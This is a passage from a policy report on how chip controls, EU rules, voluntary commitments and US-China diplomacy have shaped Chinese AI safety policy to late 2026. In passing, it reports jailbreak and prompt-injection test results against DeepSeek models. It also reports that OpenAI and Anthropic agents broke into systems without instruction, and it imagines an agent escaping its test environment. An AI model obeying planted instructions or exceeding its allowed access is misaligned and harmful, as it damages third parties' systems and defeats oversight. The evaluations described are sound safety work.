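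The controls have not prevented talks, though. China and the United States set up an AI dialogue and a line for reporting incidents in September 2026, after almost four years of restrictions. Talks might have started earlier or gone further without the controls, but there is no comparable period of advanced AI development with unrestricted US chip sales to check this against. The November rule came two months after the line opened, and China's use of the line over the following year will be better evidence of how controls affect talks than anything available so far.

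Chip controls have changed Chinese policy most on where China gets its chips and which exports it can withhold in return. There is little sign that they changed the rules on what Chinese developers must test or may release. That could satisfy an American official who only wants to slow a rival, but anyone hoping for stronger safety rules in China would need a different kind of leverage, or at least an explicit offer to ease the controls in exchange for such rules.

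## Chinese AI companies under foreign rules and voluntary commitments

Foreign rules could change Chinese AI through companies that want to sell abroad, even if Chinese regulators never copied those rules. The evidence for this comes from which warnings the companies display, which promises they sign and keep, and how their models behave when outsiders test them.

### The Brussels effect and its conditions

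*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. It is *de facto* when companies change the products they offer outside the EU because of EU rules, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar rules. China's borrowing from the GDPR was *de jure*. The paper, written before the AI Act became law, predicted that both forms were likely for parts of the Act, and that the EU would have more of this influence than the US or China.

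The *de facto* form occurs only when the European market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying, and following the rule everywhere is cheaper than making a separate European version. Rules about training are the most likely to meet the second condition, because few companies would pay to train a second large model for one region. Rules about warnings or terms of service are the least likely, since a website can easily show different text to visitors in different regions.

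NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Some of this difference may come from the training data rather than a deliberate choice. Either way, a single model's output can comply with Beijing's content rules in one language and largely depart from them in others, so a foreign rule on model output would not necessarily change what Chinese users see.

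Chinese developers rarely publish their AI sales in Europe, so it is hard to tell how much the European market is worth to them. DeepSeek had little direct revenue at stake in Italy. Its chatbot is free, and it told Italian regulators that it had no offices outside China and bought no advertising in Italy. A company like Alibaba, which sells cloud services to European businesses, has more revenue at stake.

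### Models without a seller

Releasing open-weight models further weakens Chinese developers' incentive to comply with foreign rules. At least seven Chinese developers now publish the weights of capable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report. A German hospital could download one and run it on its own servers without paying the developer or signing a contract. The EU can regulate the hospital, but the developer loses no sale if the hospital switches to another model.

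The AI Act does place duties on developers of open-weight models offered in the EU. It excuses them from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek has reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

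6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

or about a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a less compute-intensive model as a systemic risk, and newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold anyway. But efficient training may have kept some capable Chinese models out of the EU's strictest category.

### Italy and DeepSeek

The best-documented test of European rules on a Chinese AI company took place in Italy, where two regulators dealt with DeepSeek in 2025 and received very different responses.

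Italy's data protection regulator, Garante Privacy, acted first. On 28 January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, it asked the company how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that EU data law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. But Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that DeepSeek plainly offered its service to people in Italy. The order lists several breaches, including an English-only privacy policy, data stored in China without the required safeguards, and no representative in the EU. It required DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately.

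DeepSeek's website was still available after the order, and its chatbot replied in Italian when officials from Italy's competition and consumer authority tested it on 10 December 2025. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*, a consumer advice page, reports that the service returned after DeepSeek made data protection changes, but neither regulator's documents confirm this.

The consumer authority had opened its own inquiry in April 2025. It objected that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users about "hallucinations", meaning false or invented statements in a model's answers. DeepSeek's only disclaimer said that answers were AI-generated and "for reference only", and it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek did not respond when the authority first tried to notify it, so the authority published the notice in its bulletin in June. By September DeepSeek had hired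 lawyers, attended a hearing and offered changes.

In its decision of 16 December (AGCM, 2025), the authority accepted DeepSeek's offer and made it binding. It closed the case without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the changes and 120 to report on them, and could be fined up to €10 million for not complying. The table is based on DeepSeek's offer, which AGCM published as *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025).

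| Promise | When it applies | Reach outside Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use in Italian | The user has an Italian internet address | None |
| Permanent warning to check answers, with an extra one on medical, legal and financial topics | The user writes in Italian | Italian speakers anywhere |
| Staff workshops on Italian consumer law | Once, with follow-up support | Little |
| Fewer false answers, through better training data, training methods and web search | Always, since it concerns the model itself | All users, if it works |

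DeepSeek limited the changes prompted by Italy to Italian speakers where this was easy. The authority noted that the full Italian terms would be the site's first customisation for any country. In January 2026, a South China Morning Post reporter found that the website's warning was longer in Italian than in English, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

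DeepSeek does not train a separate model for Italy, so its promise to reduce false answers could have had a worldwide effect. But its offer describes much of this work as already done, including building special question-and-answer pairs, adjusting its training to penalise false answers, and adding web search. DeepSeek would probably have done most of this without Italian pressure, because every developer wants a more accurate model. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) also points out that the decision requires a report on the measures but not a measured fall in errors.

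The inquiry clearly caused the new warnings, because their wording, language and timing all match the regulator's complaint. The authority also reached similar settlements with the French developer Mistral and a Turkish chatbot service, so DeepSeek received no special treatment. The consumer authority probably got further than the data regulator because it asked for less. DeepSeek could add warnings with almost no effort, but moving European users' data out of China would have meant changing how it runs its service.

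Chinese chatbots may yet face a tougher European law, the Digital Services Act. Italy's communications regulator argued that DeepSeek was a kind of search engine under the Act, but the consumer authority doubted it. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). This makes it more plausible that the Act could cover a Chinese chatbot, although its strictest rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

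The United States has mostly excluded DeepSeek rather than setting conditions for it. *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security order, published in October 2026, removes DeepSeek and outside products developed using it from civilian federal agencies. This may protect government data, but it gives DeepSeek little reason to change its models. The Italian settlement at least let the company keep its users in return for meeting conditions.

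### The EU's code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

No Chinese developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed at all, so Chinese developers are not alone in staying out.

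Refusing to sign the code is legal, and the Act's duties have applied since August 2025 with or without a signature. But refusing suggests that Chinese developers see little value in an easier relationship with European regulators. They may sell too little in Europe to care, or they may prefer not to give a foreign government details about how they train their models. If Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction were coming true for frontier AI in China, Chinese signatures on the code should have been one of the first signs.

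### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

Companies can also adopt foreign standards voluntarily. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. Signers also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

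Seven months after the Seoul commitments, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a Chinese industry alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, to maintain safety teams and to have people attack their models to find weaknesses before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the commitments as a sign of surprising consensus with American developers on the need for safeguards. Their resemblance to the Seoul commitments makes some foreign influence likely, but the alliance has close ties to China's industry ministry, so companies may also have signed to please Chinese officials.

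AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the alliance's commitments were slightly expanded in July 2025 to give more weight to frontier risks, but that DeepSeek was no longer among the signers. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Thirteen Chinese companies have since signed separate commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

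In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published the closest Chinese equivalent of a Western company's safety framework. It covers seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception and self-replication by models. For each risk, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross.

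| Text | What a developer should do | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish thresholds for intolerable risk; stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | Zhipu and 15 other companies at first |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Run safety teams and test models before release | 17 Chinese companies |
| Shanghai framework, 2025 | Past a yellow line, strengthen safeguards and control release; past a red line, suspend development or release | A state-backed laboratory and a consultancy |
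| Western company frameworks | Test for dangerous abilities before, during and after release; halt if safeguards fall short | The company that wrote each one |

The entry for Western frameworks draws on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares early versions of those frameworks. As written, the Shanghai framework is as strict as any of them. No recent model crossed a red line in the laboratory's first tests, so nobody knows whether the laboratory would stop work if one did. More importantly, the framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, whose models people actually use.

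Chinese companies still have some contact with these ideas. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, as did British and French organisations. The report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for the most serious risks, testing systems before deployment, and keeping a way to shut them down. But it states that it does not represent the position of any institution, so it does not commit the companies to anything.

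Western companies' voluntary commitments have also weakened. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Chinese companies therefore have a less demanding Western example to follow than they did in 2024.

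### How reviewers graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. One of the experts, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
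|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

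The three Chinese companies did worst at testing for dangerous abilities and relatively well on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta. None of the three had published a safety framework, and Z.ai was more than a year past the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

Signing a Western commitment was a poor predictor of a company's grade. Mistral, which is based in the EU and signed the full EU code, came last. All six companies outside the top three received an F for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, and none of the top three scored above a D+.

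Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. In the previous edition (2025), they had also commended some practices that Chinese law requires. People whom Graylin and colleagues met in China in July 2026 similarly said that Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance with rules. Several also argued that American chip controls left developers with less compute for testing. If developers do treat safety as compliance, a new testing rule from Beijing would probably change their practices more than another voluntary pledge would.

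The index relies mostly on what companies publish, so a company that tests its models privately can score badly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index also favours companies that share the institute's views, because its indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. This bias could easily explain a small difference in the table, such as Z.ai's lead over xAI, but probably not the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

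### How the models behaved in tests

Direct tests depend less on what a company chooses to publish. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that in September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey harmful instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

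The July 2026 hacking tests of Kimi K3 pointed to a similar weakness, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But the tests do not show how much better protected the American models were, because UK AISI and CAISI had switched off those models' safeguards.

CAISI has an interest in these results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls and promotes American AI abroad. But Concordia AI, a Chinese evaluator, found a similar difference. Its monitoring platform covers models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that in late 2025 only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards. Google's models fell short. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia works closely with Chinese developers and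 helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has little reason to make Chinese models look worse than they are.

China also has official tests. In 2026 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). A public certificate gives a company a commercial reason to improve. Entry is voluntary, however, so the results may leave out the weakest models.

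### Signs of change in 2026

In its first report of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse had improved across the industry, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after updating its platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices can rise because models become more capable, even if their safeguards have not weakened.

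Some Chinese companies also changed their safety practices that autumn. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. Later that month it reported that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's help with offensive hacking, about three months after the British and American testers had found K3's safeguards inadequate. Moonshot may have been responding to that finding or to concerns within China. The country's AI regulator had warned in September about loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, and Chinese officials were already worried about AI hacking.

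The effect of these changes depends partly on how users access the model. Moonshot can block a dangerous request on its own website, but anyone who has downloaded K3's weights can run the model without that filter and retrain it to refuse less.

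## The diplomatic record: summits and talks from 2023 to 2026

Governments also try to influence each other directly through summits and official talks. Since 2023 China has signed several international statements on AI, written some of its own, and held AI talks with the United States under two presidents. Hardly any of the resulting texts are binding, so working out whether they changed anything takes some care.

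A joint statement shows that every signatory accepted the same wording, though perhaps because it was vague. After many meetings, each government publishes only its own summary, or readout. If the same promise appears in both readouts, both sides probably made it. A point that appears in only one may reflect a disagreement, or something the other government preferred not to tell its public. Officials' later actions are better evidence than joint statements or readouts, but they are harder to find because a government has little reason to announce that it received a warning or borrowed a testing method.

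### China at the AI summits and the UN

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm but left each government to decide how to respond. China did not join a smaller group of governments that agreed the next day to work with companies on testing new models.

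The table compares what China and the United States did with the main multilateral texts since then.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Supported | Proposed |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Proposed | Supported |
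| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| Vote on members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | For | Against |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China's conduct changed less than America's. In 2024 the Biden administration signed the Seoul ministerial statement, but China did not. The signatories wanted shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or evades human oversight. In 2025 China signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the Trump administration refused to sign. Basu (2026) recalls in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that Vice President JD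 Vance told the Paris summit that America's priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety were a hindrance. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the American delegation promoted sales of American chips and models.

China gave up very little by signing the Paris statement, because it contained few specifics about dangerous models. China has generally supported broad texts and avoided more detailed ones drafted by Western governments. Possible reasons are that it objects to the details and that Chinese diplomats had little part in writing those texts.

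In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence about AI but cannot make rules. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members six months later, 117 countries, including China, supported the list, and only the United States and Paraguay opposed it. China voted with most American allies, but its support did not commit it to following the panel's advice.

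France led the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Only six countries and ten companies signed, so China's absence is weak evidence of its attitude.

### China's own programme

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, for keeping AI under human control, and for an international governing body within the UN framework. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries and attempts to cut others off from AI technology. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before the announcement. China must have drafted most of the text earlier, but these objections were clearly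 aimed at the United States.

China's 2023 initiative already contained the phrase "under human control", and the Chinese ethical norms of 2021 had a similar one. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Xi's use of the phrase in a September 2026 call for AI to stay "under human control" closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, but Xi had no need to borrow it from them.

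In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its 13 points included safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and it named the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. The UN suits China better than the Western summits, where the host chooses whom to invite, because every member country has a vote in the General Assembly and most members are developing countries. Basu thinks Beijing also increasingly believes it can control the UN.

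Li proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the same event. According to Roytburg, it began work in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Two months earlier, Basu had written that developing countries used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese training sessions but had not backed China's proposed institutions. The launch makes that judgement somewhat out of date, though 29 countries are only about 15% of the UN's membership. More than 140 countries had co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, and about 80 countries and UN bodies belong to a "Group of Friends" on capacity-building, which China and Zambia chair. Fewer countries seem to support China's programme when it requires more commitment from them, although the new organisation may gain members.

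The programme appeals to developing countries because many of them worry more about being left without AI than about AI being too powerful. China offers them training, cheap infrastructure and models they can run themselves, and has opened cooperation centres for Laos and for the BRICS group of emerging economies. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a criticism of American chip controls and of any safety regime that would favour a few leading closed models. Countries without an advanced AI industry have an obvious interest in that argument, whatever they think of China's political system.

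Basu sees a drawback for these countries. He thinks China wants to spread a form of governance that strengthens states over individuals, and that Chinese language models might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use them. NIST's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that the censorship depends on the language, and users can retrain open-weight models. But a government that wants to censor its own citizens might welcome the restrictions and keep them without pressure from Beijing.

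### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued separate readouts and no joint statement. The American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had supported a leading role for the UN.

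The delegations were also poorly matched. The White House and State Department sent officials who worked on technology, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. That official could explain China's position on American policy but had no authority over the agencies that test Chinese models. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

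When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their readouts, so neither could easily claim later that it had only listened to the other.

There is reasonable evidence that the United States influenced China's decision. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar declarations, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. China agreed six months later, even though it had suspended separate nuclear arms control talks that July to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

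The Lima promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control was easy to make, because no nuclear power has announced a wish to let a computer decide on a launch and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision to themselves. The promise doesn't define human control, so a commander could still rely on AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, with only minutes to check whether the system was right. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance. Two months before Lima, China also declined to endorse the broader blueprint on military AI in Seoul, so its agreement on nuclear launch did not come from a general willingness to accept limits on military AI.

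### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, saying the meeting had moved AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were uncertain how much the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

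The talks became more concrete in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. According to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first under the Trump administration, but officials had already met in Geneva before then.

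As a Politburo member, He Lifeng has far more authority than the official who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. But he and Bessent also handle the trade dispute, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily disrupt the AI talks.

After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The table compares China's wording, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with the White House's, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

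| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
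| What to call AI | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The texts are so alike that negotiators must have settled most of the wording together, which makes this a firmer agreement than anything from Geneva. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the White House text is not an agreement about controlling machines that surpass humans. The Chinese foreign ministry kept the ordinary term, despite the American statement that both sides had adopted the new one.

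Both governments also announced progress on crisis communication between their armed forces, with a memorandum to follow. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

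Trump's remarks made that seem necessary. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 29 September, days after the agreement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He added that the United States already worked with Xi's government in many ways. Trump may have been distinguishing joint rules, which he opposed, from talks and warnings, which he had just approved, but Chinese officials could reasonably wonder how long that distinction would last.

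### What the incident channel still lacks

People have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. It could help if an AI system caused damage that looked like a deliberate attack. For example, if an American company's agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the American government had not ordered the intrusion, and could help Chinese engineers stop it.

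For that to work, the company would have to notice the problem and tell its own government. Officials would have to decide it was serious enough to report, then reach someone in China with the authority to act. The Chinese side would then have to believe them. In September the two governments agreed only to have a line. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

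The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. Bessent originally proposed covering only incidents related to national security, but the published texts refer to AI incidents in general. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models from many countries. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model. No government had ordered the attack, and it is hard to tell whether officials would have thought it serious enough to report to Beijing. Reporting every such case might make the channel too busy to be useful, but warnings might come too late if officials reported only disasters.

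Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. A warning could reveal how capable a secret model is, or how badly its developer controlled it. A hotline is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two countries already had a military hotline.

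### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

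Testing is a sensible subject for such talks because both governments already do some of it. China requires tests before a model's public release. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. The two systems cover partly different things, but the two countries could discuss how to measure hacking ability, for example, without either adopting the other's rules. Such discussions might carry risks, since detailed tests for dangerous abilities can also show a developer how to improve those abilities.

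Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks. The article includes remarks by Trump on Taiwan and on China-U.S. relations in general, but none on AI.

That day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though he accepted that the technology's harmful side needed careful management. He then told NBC News that he and Xi both saw guardrails, at least at a minimal level, as a good thing. Asked what a minimal level meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), the Danish newspaper B.T.'s version of a Reuters report. He also told Fox News that both leaders supported safety regulation and would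 work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026).

These statements are compatible if Trump opposes rules made by international bodies but would accept light rules that Washington and Beijing set for themselves. Still, his position had changed noticeably since 29 September, when he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all. Xi may have helped persuade him, but Trump was also under pressure at home. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into customers' systems without being instructed to, and members of both parties were asking for regulation.

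It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and the leaders did discuss AI there, but neither Xinhua's account nor the reports of Trump's interviews mention a separate session of the dialogue. Officials might have met without announcing it. The date was one of the few specific promises in the September texts, so missing it would be a poor start, but a delay of a few weeks would matter much less than the talks stopping altogether, as they did after Geneva. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

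### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials have continued to discuss AI during periods when governments did not. The best-known unofficial dialogue on frontier AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior Chinese and Western researchers. Signatories of its statements have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Xue Lan, who has chaired a committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, has also taken part.

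| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Registration of models above a certain capability; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps make weapons of mass destruction, conducts serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | International preparation for AI emergencies; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
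| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before deployment; red lines that countries can check; more work on AI that is safe by design |

These statements are much more specific than anything the two governments have signed. They show that prominent Chinese scientists will publicly sign demands for strict limits on AI, and that Chinese authorities let them do so, even in Beijing and Shanghai. But the organisers invite people who already take these dangers seriously, so the signatures are poor evidence of what most Chinese researchers or officials think.

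It is hard to trace any Chinese policy to the meetings. The strongest candidate is the Shanghai framework of July 2025, since the Beijing statement had listed many of the same risks 16 months earlier. Its drafters very probably knew that statement, but they could also have taken the risks from Western companies' frameworks.

The link between the scientists' requests and Chinese policy is weaker for emergency planning. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes early warning and emergency response for AI, as the Venice statement had recommended. But the Chinese government also writes emergency plans for other hazards, such as floods and epidemics, and the Party leadership had called for a system to oversee AI safety in July 2024, two months before the scientists met in Venice. No government has adopted the most demanding request, that a third of research budgets go to safety.

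An older dialogue may have contributed to the nuclear statement. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University began talks on AI and national security in 2019 and discussed how to keep AI from starting or worsening a military crisis. By the time Biden and Xi met in Lima, experts on both sides had worked on the issue for five years, which could have made the officials' job easier. But no public account from the Chinese side credits the dialogue, and American officials were also asking for the commitment directly.

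Unofficial talks probably have the most effect when someone inside the Chinese system is already looking for an argument to use. For example, domestic supporters of the China AI Safety and Development Association used the prospect of joining a foreign network to press their government. Yao and Xue have the standing to make such arguments. Xi wrote Yao a public letter in 2024 praising his teaching. The letter shows that Yao is respected, but not that Xi would accept his advice on red lines.

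### How sincere is China's position?

Some observers see the official statements as signs of real convergence. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon, or a runaway program to start a war, and both have faced models with alarming hacking abilities. These shared interests do not depend on trust, and they best explain the nuclear statement and the incident channel, since each country is safer if the other does not mistake an accident for an attack.

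Sceptics could call much of the rest cheap talk, the game theory term for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. A government could say that AI must stay under human control whether or not it meant to restrain its AI developers. Xi has repeated the phrase for years, and in that time China's binding rules have not required developers to test whether a model could escape control. When he discussed the issue in Shenzhen, he made no specific proposal either.

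Basu argues instead that China uses governance to gain influence. It can present itself as responsible, win friends among developing countries, and write its preference for state control into international norms while the United States withdraws. This explanation fits the new cooperation organisation well, and it accounts for why China condemns restrictions on technology in its initiatives as firmly as it warns about risks. But seeking influence does not make China's safety concerns false. Basu points out that the United States promoted its own values and companies through the rules of the early internet. Some of those rules were still useful to other countries.

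The incident channel is the best evidence that Western diplomacy can get China to join a specific AI safety arrangement. The United States proposed it, and China agreed within about a week. The channel is weaker evidence that diplomacy can change Chinese policy, because China would have had its own reasons to want warnings from the country with the most advanced models. The agreement does not require Chinese companies to change how they build or release AI.

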